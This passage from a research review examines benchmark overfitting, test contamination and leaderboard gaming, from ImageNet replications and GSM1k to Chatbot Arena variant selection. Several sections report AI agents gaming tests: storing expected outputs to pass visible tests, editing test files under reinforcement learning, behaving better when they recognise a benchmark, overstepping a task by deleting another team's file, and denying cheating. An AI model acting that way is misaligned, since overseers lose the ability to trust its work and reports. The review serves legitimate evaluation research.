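Gallego also derived a limit on how far feedback can inflate a score, using the same argument as for adaptive reuse of any test. Here k is the number of bits of feedback, and a loop that reveals only whether each new version beat the old one gives one bit per round. With N randomly drawn configurations and a chance β of being wrong, the inflation is at most

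r = B × √(((k + 1) log 2 + log(1/β)) / (2N)),

where B is the range of possible scores. For a fixed β, the limit grows roughly as √(k/N).

For ten rounds of one bit each, three configurations and 95% confidence, the limit on inflation is 1.33 times the whole range, so it guarantees nothing. Limiting inflation to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. The models in the experiment received much more than one bit per round because they saw their exact speed on every configuration. Gallego counts 1,920 bits over ten rounds, which would require about 67,000 configurations for the same limit.

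To show that no guarantee can grow more slowly than √(k/N), Gallego constructed an attack. Suppose configurations come in m equally common types, and a program can recognise each type and do well or badly on it. The attacker arranges the types in pairs. For each pair, the attacker submits a program that does well on the first type and badly on the second, and learns whether it beats a neutral program. The answer shows which of the two types happens to be more common in the test. The final program does well on the more common type in each pair and badly on the other. Its true average is the same as the neutral program's, because all types are equally common in the population, but its expected test score is higher by at least

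(σ/8) × √(m/N),

where σ is the amount gained or lost on each type. The attack uses m/2 bits, so the inflation again grows as √(k/N). With 48 configurations of 12 types and the largest possible σ, six bits are enough to gain at least 3 points out of 100 on average. In simulations the gain was about 14 points.

Neither result predicts the 30% failure rate, because the attack is purpose-built and the theory assumes randomly drawn configurations, whereas the experiment used three fixed ones. Another theorem is more useful for designing tests. If the configuration can take a vast number of values, each very unlikely, a program can prepare for only a tiny share of them and gains almost nothing by singling out particular values. In two of Gallego's tasks, GPT-5.5 had prepared for sizes that were powers of two, and held-out sizes such as 192 and 1,536 exposed this. A wide choice of values does not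 protect against overfitted strategies that don't single out any value.

### Longer programming tasks

Most software is far larger than a GPU routine. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 projects, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees a specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test may need both in one query. The specification requires such combinations to work, and a reference program for each project passes every test.

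The measure is the proxy gap, which is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever model they used, so most of the variation in the gap came from the hidden tests.

- **Task length.** The gap at the 90th percentile of runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size is a crude predictor, though, with an R² of only 0.21.
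- **Model.** Models with higher scores on MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exams, tended to have smaller gaps. Even the strongest models had some gap.
- **Optimisation steps.** The typical gap did not close as agents made more revisions, and in several settings it grew late in the run. Changing how the system chose which version to revise did not remove it. With Claude Code, an Anthropic coding agent, the gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three search methods.

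An attempt to build a C compiler shows over-optimisation most clearly. The search first produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced and selected a program that only stored the expected outputs for the visible tests. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features failed when combined. For example, a database program with this problem passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

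Part of the gap is probably distribution shift, although Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking. Combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time, so an honest but weak programmer would also do worse on the hidden tests. This could explain much of the difference between strong and weak models.

Their own case study supports this reading. They tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without access to SpecBench's visible tests. It passed 97.8% of those tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. This 14.5-point gap cannot come from gaming the visible tests, because the model never used them. Most of the compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs, and the test suite used to develop it did not check that such programs were rejected.

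Adding combinations of features to the visible tests cut the gap for one database from 35 points to 9, but raised the gap for the C compiler by 25 points.

An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, followed agents optimising GPU programs for 100 steps. The visible measure was how fast a program ran on its own, and the hidden measure was how fast a whole model trained with it. The share of tasks with a visible gain but no hidden gain rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Some of this rise may be automatic, because a task can count only once the agent has found a visible gain. A genuine speedup in a small part of training may also not measurably speed up the whole.

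The group asked agents to review their own work for signs of reward hacking. When agents did this after every visible improvement, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on GPU tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm-design problems.

### How reinforcement learning spreads cheating

In these experiments, selection acted only on the model's programs and the model stayed fixed, but reinforcement learning can build the behaviour into the model itself. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file for its answer and the file containing the test. The proxy reward was 1 if the test passed. The true reward, which was not used in training, was 1 if the answer solved the original puzzle. Passing the test without solving the puzzle counted as hacking.

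With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight open models learned to hack. The others got better at the puzzles despite the flawed reward.

The researchers then took models that had not learned to hack and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. The models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B were hacking over 96% of the time, although Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever did. As hacking spread, true reward fell, and some models stopped solving puzzles they had previously solved.

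A few examples can matter so much because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour already earns reward. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of attempts, and training compares eight attempts at each puzzle. About 8% of these groups of eight will contain a cheat. If the puzzle is too hard for the model to solve honestly, only the cheat earns the reward, so training makes cheating more common in later groups.

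To test how the share of bad examples affects hacking, Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated. Hacking began later with 5% than with the larger shares. In Qwen2.5-3B, the hacking rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at roughly 45% to 52% with the larger ones.

The models in this experiment were small and the loophole was unusually easy to find, so the hacking rates provide little evidence about commercial systems. The weakness in the training data is more realistic, because developers commonly keep examples that pass an automatic check, and this filter cannot remove examples that passed by cheating.

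### Agents chosen on a hidden score

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that hacking fell when their system selected agents using a score separate from the one the agents saw. The system rewrites the code around an agent's language model. This code controls how the agent searches, what it remembers and which solution it returns. Each version of the agent works on a set of tasks using visible scores. The system then grades the solutions on private data and keeps the new version only if its grade beats the previous best.

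Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The researchers then measured hacking on GPU programming, which had not been used to select the rewrites. They tested 38 combinations of a GPU program and a model-training task and compared each program's speed in isolation with its effect on training.

| Agent | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 55% |
| Best after 47 rewrites | 39% |
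| Best after 85 rewrites | 32% |
| Built by people | 39% |

The fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine combinations out of 38, and the final agent and the human-built one differ by only three. All the agents used the same language model during selection, so the improvement in their private grades came from the surrounding code. Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites reduced hacking. One candidate is an instruction in the final agent to remember that there is a private test and write solutions that generalise. The experiment also had no comparison group of agents selected on visible scores, so it cannot show that private grading caused the decline in hacking.

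### Do more capable models cheat less?

In December 2026, press reports said that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were much less likely to cheat than rival models. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating includes both tampering with the scorer and crossing other boundaries. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. The benchmark therefore measures something broader than a gap between visible and hidden scores.

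The table combines results from the tracker, Faisal and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
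| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures mainly compare developers, not successive generations of the same model. The results for the two Google models suggest a large improvement, but Flash is Google's cheaper line, so the two aren't directly comparable.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, offers a closer comparison, although the author calls the results very tentative. In one environment with a deliberate loophole, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. Adding a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced the rate to 53% for Fable 5.1 and to 7% for Fable 5.2. Some of the newer model's good behaviour may therefore depend on recognising a test. It also tailored its work to the test cases in an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring.

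Across a wider set of environments, peralice found cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, though the two models had identical rates in Gray Swan's test. Cheating rates depend on the scenarios as well as the model, so a low rate on one new benchmark cannot establish a general decline. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Constantin (2026) adds in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most denied it when asked.

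The amount of cheating researchers find also depends on how they look for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, searched for cheating by OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It first looked at runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run on the affected tasks and found far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed. Hidden tests can also miss cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that an AI judge was very good at detecting clear cases of hacking in programming tasks and that adding hidden tests improved detection only a little.

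Evidence conflicts on whether more capable models exploit tests more. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. But in an experiment described by NIST, the US standards institute, more capable models generally cheated more on versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often, but finds that they hack in more sophisticated ways.

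These findings are compatible if models cheat mostly when they cannot find an honest solution. A stronger model can solve more of a fixed set of tasks honestly, so its gap on that set narrows. When it cannot solve a task honestly, its greater skill makes it better at finding an exploit. Since people give stronger models harder work, the gap in everyday use could stay the same or grow while benchmark results improve.

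None of these experiments can show how often agents game tests in everyday use. Several were built around a known loophole, and others let the agent work unattended for many rounds, guided only by a score. A software team might read the code, stop the agent earlier or notice a fault when customers complain, but it might also have weaker tests than the researchers did. Measuring the rate directly would require a random sample of real jobs and new tests written after the agents had finished.

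## Old models on newly made tests

Researchers can remake a test to find out how much of a public score remains on new cases. They follow the original procedure as closely as possible, run existing models on both tests, and compare the scores and rankings. The models' developers cannot have tuned them to the new test, because it did not exist yet.

Scores usually fall on the new test, and the pattern of the drops helps to separate adaptive overfitting from distribution shift.

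### Two image benchmarks

In 2019, after almost a decade of intense competition on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues made new versions of both tests. In CIFAR-10, models sort tiny pictures into ten classes. Its new version had 2,000 images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two graduate students stood in for the original labellers. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images. For these, the researchers returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr and used only pictures from a similar period, which crowdworkers checked under instructions close to the original ones.

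Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed. When given five guesses per ImageNet image, the best model lost 6 points, equivalent to about five years of progress.

| Test | Model | Old score | New score | Drop (points) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
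| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

The old scores predicted the new ones closely. In percentage points, the best-fitting lines were

CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7

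ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2.

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes were 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19, so both slopes were clearly above one.

### Why the slope matters

Suppose an early model scores 80% on the old test and has a true accuracy of 79%. After ten years of tuning, another model scores 90% but has a true accuracy of only 85%. True accuracy has risen 6 points for a 10-point rise in score, a slope of 0.6. Strong adaptive overfitting should produce a slope below one, because later models' scores depend more on chance features of the old test. On CIFAR-10, however, a gain of 10 points on the old test went with a gain of about 17 on the new one.

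A harder test can produce a slope above one without any overfitting. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, and difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill s gets an image of difficulty t right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is again the normal distribution function. Its accuracy over the whole test is then

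accuracy = Φ(z), where z = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

If the new images are harder on average but no more varied, μ rises, which lowers z by the same amount for every classifier. A strong classifier loses fewer percentage points of accuracy because fewer images are borderline for it.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this model closely. The best network's z fell from 2.14 to 1.70, and that of random features, a method older than the networks in the test, fell from 1.06 to 0.62. Both drops were about 0.44, although the network's accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points and that of random features by 12.5.

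Comparing losses in z is a stricter check than comparing slopes. A harder test pushes the slope above one anyway, which could hide a little overfitting. On ImageNet, AlexNet and an even older method each lost about 0.32, while the newer networks that Recht and colleagues list in their summary lost 0.34 to 0.36. If that difference comes from overfitting at all, it accounts for roughly one point of the roughly 11-point drop in accuracy.

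The remaining possible explanation is distribution shift, which can arise easily, as an experiment with ImageNet photographs shows. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures. The sets differed in how many crowdworkers had agreed that each picture showed its class.

| Average share of workers who selected the picture | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
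|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of pictures changed accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the range covering nearly all the convolutional networks in the study. But this doesn't fully explain the drop, because models still did much worse on the set used for the main ImageNet results, where agreement was 73%, close to the 71% for the original pictures. Some other difference in how people chose the pictures must have mattered. It may affect only machines, since people tested on CIFAR-10 did about as well on the new images that models got wrong most often as on the equivalent old ones.

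Recht and colleagues point out one kind of adaptive overfitting that their design cannot detect. If reusing a test inflated every model's score by the same amount, the models' ranking and the slope of new scores against old ones would not change. Detecting this would require a new test drawn from exactly the same population as the old one.

### Competitions with a secret second test

Participants in Kaggle competitions see their scores on a public leaderboard while they work, but the winner is whoever scores highest on a separate secret test, according to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in a 2019 meta-analysis of over one hundred competitions. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), the secret tests were fresh and identically distributed, so distribution shift could not hide overfitting or be mistaken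 for it.

The meta-analysis found little sign of substantial overfitting. It also found that the public leaderboards predicted the order of the final results very well, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes. This makes it unlikely that ordinary test reuse inflates all scores by a similar large amount, at least in competitions.

Unlike companies that advertise their scores on public benchmarks, Kaggle participants have a good reason to distrust small gains on the public leaderboard, since scores on a secret test determine who wins. Competitions also usually last months, whereas researchers used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for years.

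*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured the inflation by causing it deliberately. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. For each of eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, the researchers tried 30 random combinations of settings. They picked the best combination once by score on a separate validation set and once by score on the test itself. They repeated this 30 times with different divisions of the data, training 36,000 models in total.

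Choosing settings by their test score always raised the average result slightly, by between 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. In most cases the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. The researchers also tried their CIFAR-10 models on the new test that Recht and colleagues had made, where the advantage of test-tuned settings was too small to distinguish from noise.

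When every model could be tuned on the test set, only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places in the rankings across the five benchmarks, and the best model stayed the same. But when one model was tuned on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 models gained at least one place.

This is evidence about mild pressure, because random search does not learn from earlier scores and 30 attempts are few compared with a decade of research by competing groups. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that build on earlier results could cause more overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a broader analysis of tuning, found no overtuning in about 60% of runs and some in the rest.

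### GSM1k, a twin for a school-maths test

Language models add the problem of contamination, which was less of a concern for image classifiers trained on a fixed set of pictures.

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school-maths word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a matching set called GSM1k. The company Scale AI paid people to write the new problems without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a given number of steps. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 original problems, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the researchers kept 1,205, chosen so that the sizes of the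 answers matched those in GSM8K.

They also checked that the two tests were equally hard:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- Two older language models, whose developers could not have trained them on GSM8K, scored about the same on both.

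The new test is therefore probably no harder than the old one, and may be slightly easier. The table gives results for some of the more than 60 models in the study. The last column comes from a repeat that used a different answer format and took the worked examples in the prompt from outside GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
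| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The largest drop was 8 points. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, from May 2024, gave 13 points, but the revised paper replaced that figure. Scale AI's web page about the study still gives the old one.

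Zhang and colleagues found that the Phi and Mistral families scored higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. The contrast between weak and strong models is fairly convincing, but the drops for individual models are less so. Chance alone can produce a difference of about 4 points for a model that scores around 40%, and the largest of more than 60 drops is probably partly due to chance. Switching to the other prompt also reduced the average drop for the four Phi-3 models from 2.9 points to 1.4.

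Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 solved just over half of the GSM1k problems, almost as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

### How much of the drop was memorisation?

To look for contamination, Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. A model usually assigns a higher probability to a passage it has seen in training. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score on the new test, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

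The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6, but the main text gives 0.36 as the correlation itself. The main text also reports a p-value of 0.03. With a few dozen models, a correlation of 0.36 would give about that p-value, while a correlation of 0.6 would give a much smaller one. If 0.36 is the correlation, the measure of memorisation accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranking of drops.

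Some models did not fit the pattern. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data, but their scores barely dropped. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it did not assign the test text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it using a reward model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems. A model could also overfit without being trained on any test questions if its developers collected training problems that resemble the benchmark, or released whichever version of the model scored best on it.

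The best models' scores may have hardly dropped because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The newsletter Import AI (2024) describes a similar result from Apple's GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Small open models did far worse on the altered problems, while models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini were affected much less.

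These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and school arithmetic is easy for current ones. Zhang and colleagues also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so a small drop for a newer model might only mean that it was trained on both tests.

### Training on the test task

A new test made by the same method as an old one has the same format. If a developer has prepared a model for that format, the preparation helps equally on both tests, so the model's score does not drop on the new one.

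In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, for example by adding similar exercises to the training data. It doesn't require any test questions to leak, and the researchers do not consider it malpractice. But it can distort comparisons, since one model family may seem better than another only because its developers trained it more on such exercises.

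Suppose two models each have the knowledge to answer 60% of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test. If they guess on the rest, both should score 70%. But one model has never been trained on the format, and it picks a letter at random on half of all the questions, including ones it could answer. It should then score (70% + 25%) / 2 = 47.5%, despite having the same knowledge.

Format can make an even bigger difference. In the GSM1k study, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter maths model scored 19% on GSM8K with one prompt and 76% with the other. The automatic checker could mark a correct answer wrong if it was in an unexpected format, which probably explains much of the difference.

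Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before testing. On MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exams, newer models had seemed to perform better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. After the adjustment, they found that old and new models followed the same trend. Accuracy also began to rise at much smaller model sizes, so familiarity with the test partly explained why an ability had seemed to emerge suddenly in large models.

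Whether the unadjusted score is misleading depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone choosing a model to answer multiple-choice questions should count the gain from practice as a real improvement, since it carries over to new questions, but someone using MMLU to measure general knowledge should not. The adjusted score describes a model that the evaluator has fine-tuned, not the one people will use. Evaluators also need to be able to fine-tune every model in the comparison, which developers of closed models may not allow.

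### Benchmarks that labs advertise

Another approach is to compare benchmarks that developers have a reason to optimise for with benchmarks that they seem to ignore. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with data from the research group Epoch AI. They first put models and benchmarks on a common scale using

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

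To check for gaming, they counted a benchmark as optimised for if at least one of eight major developers had publicly reported a result on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. This left nine benchmarks that counted as optimised for and ten that did not. They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group.

Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the advertised benchmarks. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year of progress, although at 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth, or about two and a half months. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random. These splits often produced differences as large, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37, so the result was not statistically significant.

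With only 19 benchmarks, this test could easily miss a moderate amount of gaming. If the differences between random groups are roughly normal, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that their standard deviation was about 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test was two-sided or one-sided. A significant result would then require a difference of about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress. The ten best models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so gaming could have changed their order without the test detecting it.

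The grouping is also crude, because one report from one developer was enough to put a benchmark in the advertised group, even if the other seven ignored it. Averaging over all models would dilute the effect if only a few developers gamed their scores. Even a significant difference would be ambiguous, because developers naturally report results in areas, such as coding, where they have worked to make their models more useful. The study is reasonable evidence against very large, widespread inflation on recent benchmarks, but it provides little evidence about any particular model.

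### Hardt's case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the work on training on the test task, argues that people should expect reliable rankings from benchmarks, not reliable scores. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

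The image tests support his view. ImageNet scores could change by 14 points depending on which correctly labelled pictures the researchers chose, so 83% accuracy on the original test was a poor guide to accuracy on other pictures. But the choice affected all models similarly, and a researcher who picked a model by the old ranking would usually have picked well. Rankings may have held up because researchers mostly respond to clear improvements, much as the Ladder does. If some models have had more preparation than others, giving them all the same practice may make the ranking meaningful again.

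Rankings are least reliable among models with similar scores, which is often where people most want to use them. On the new ImageNet test, the model previously in fourth place moved up to first and the previous leader fell to third, although both scored 72.2%. The margin of error was about one point either way, so neither test could show which model was better.

A ranking can also mislead when only some developers have prepared for the test. Math-Shepherd scored higher than Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K, but on GSM1k it was 5 points behind Llama and 7 behind Claude. Fregonara and colleagues saw the same problem when only one model's settings came from the test. Commercial developers differ in how hard they work on a given benchmark, and outsiders seldom know by how much.

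Most of the reassuring evidence also comes from benchmarks with a single ranking, so Allouah and Duchi's objection about feedback on many criteria applies here too.

Some decisions also depend on the score itself. A hospital that wants to use a model to read scans needs to know how often it will be wrong, not just whether it makes fewer mistakes than its competitors. The models that did best on the original ImageNet test still ranked near the top on the new one, but they made about 28 mistakes in every 100 photographs instead of 17.

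## Public leaderboards and benchmarks in use

Scores on several of the best-known public tests have turned out to be less meaningful than they seemed, for different reasons. On Chatbot Arena, some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published one score. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, models had seen some of the answers in training, and many of the automatic tests rejected correct solutions. The main problem with its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, was faulty tasks.

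### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, opened in 2023. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. Visitors keep asking new questions, so developers have no fixed list of answers to train on.

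An "experimental chat version" of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the LMArena leaderboard in April 2025. The standard version ranked only 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, in which its answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

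LMArena can adjust its ranking for the length and formatting of answers, which it calls style control. With that adjustment, the experimental model fell from second place to fifth. That drop is small compared with the gap to the other version, which ranked 32nd, so the two versions probably differed in other ways that voters noticed.

Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand. But it fits what happened on the Arena, where Meta tuned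 one model to please voters and released another, which could mislead people even if no test items had leaked.

### The best of 27 variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 anonymous variants on the Arena before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. Developers could see how each variant scored and make only one public.

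This practice inflates scores even if all the variants are equally good, because each score is estimated from a limited number of votes. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 20 points too high. Based on that score, the winner would be expected to get 53% of the votes against an equally good model, instead of 50%.

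| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain, standard error of 10 | Expected gain, standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

A standard error of 10 is realistic. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, submitted the same Cohere model to the Arena twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between the two copies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who may publish either score will publish 1069, so ordinary noise is enough to inflate the published result.

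The paper's larger estimates have much weaker support. In one passage, simulated testing of 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 variants raises it by about 50. If scores are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of 65 points and the second requires 27. LMArena fairly objected that the choice of spread was arbitrary and unrelated to the real Arena.

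LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches a standard error of 5 in the table. It added that the bias disappears as new votes come in. The speed depends on the number of new votes. Between evenly matched models, a standard error of 10 corresponds to roughly 1,200 votes. If the winner of 27 such tests then collects 2,000 new votes and the site pools them with the old ones, the expected bias falls from 20 points to about 7.5. Using only the new votes would remove the bias immediately.

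### Luck, real differences and voters' tastes

Developers rarely test identical variants. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. A 38-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is a good thing, and the gain in score is real to the extent that it reflects a better model. Suppose the variants' real appeal and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The formula for selecting on a noisy measure then predicts that the highest-scoring of 27 variants will score about 28 points above the average variant, with half of that lead due to luck.

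The real half of the improvement in score still only measures appeal to people who vote on the Arena. Singh and colleagues note that these users lean towards software developers and that prompts have a length limit. A company choosing a model to summarise long contracts may care little about how well it answers programming questions or short prompts.

LMArena's first reply to the paper stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison, who writes a widely read AI blog, was disappointed that the reply did not address part of the paper's argument. The rule would have stopped Meta from advertising a score for a model it never released, but a developer could still test several variants and release the one that scored highest partly by luck.

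The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, and they found no private tests by academic laboratories. LMArena replies that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit variants, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. Even if open to every developer, such a policy could still mainly help companies with dozens of variants to submit.

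Under LMArena's rules of May 2025, all developers may test several variants before release, subject to capacity, and receive the results privately. If a developer has tested more than ten in parallel, the site marks the released model's score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes. A developer who tests exactly ten gets no label, though with a standard error of 10 points, the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring variant is 15 points. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to limit developers to about three variants and publish every score permanently. A limit of three would have kept the gain to about 8 points, and publishing every score would have let readers correct for it themselves.

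### Training on the Arena's questions

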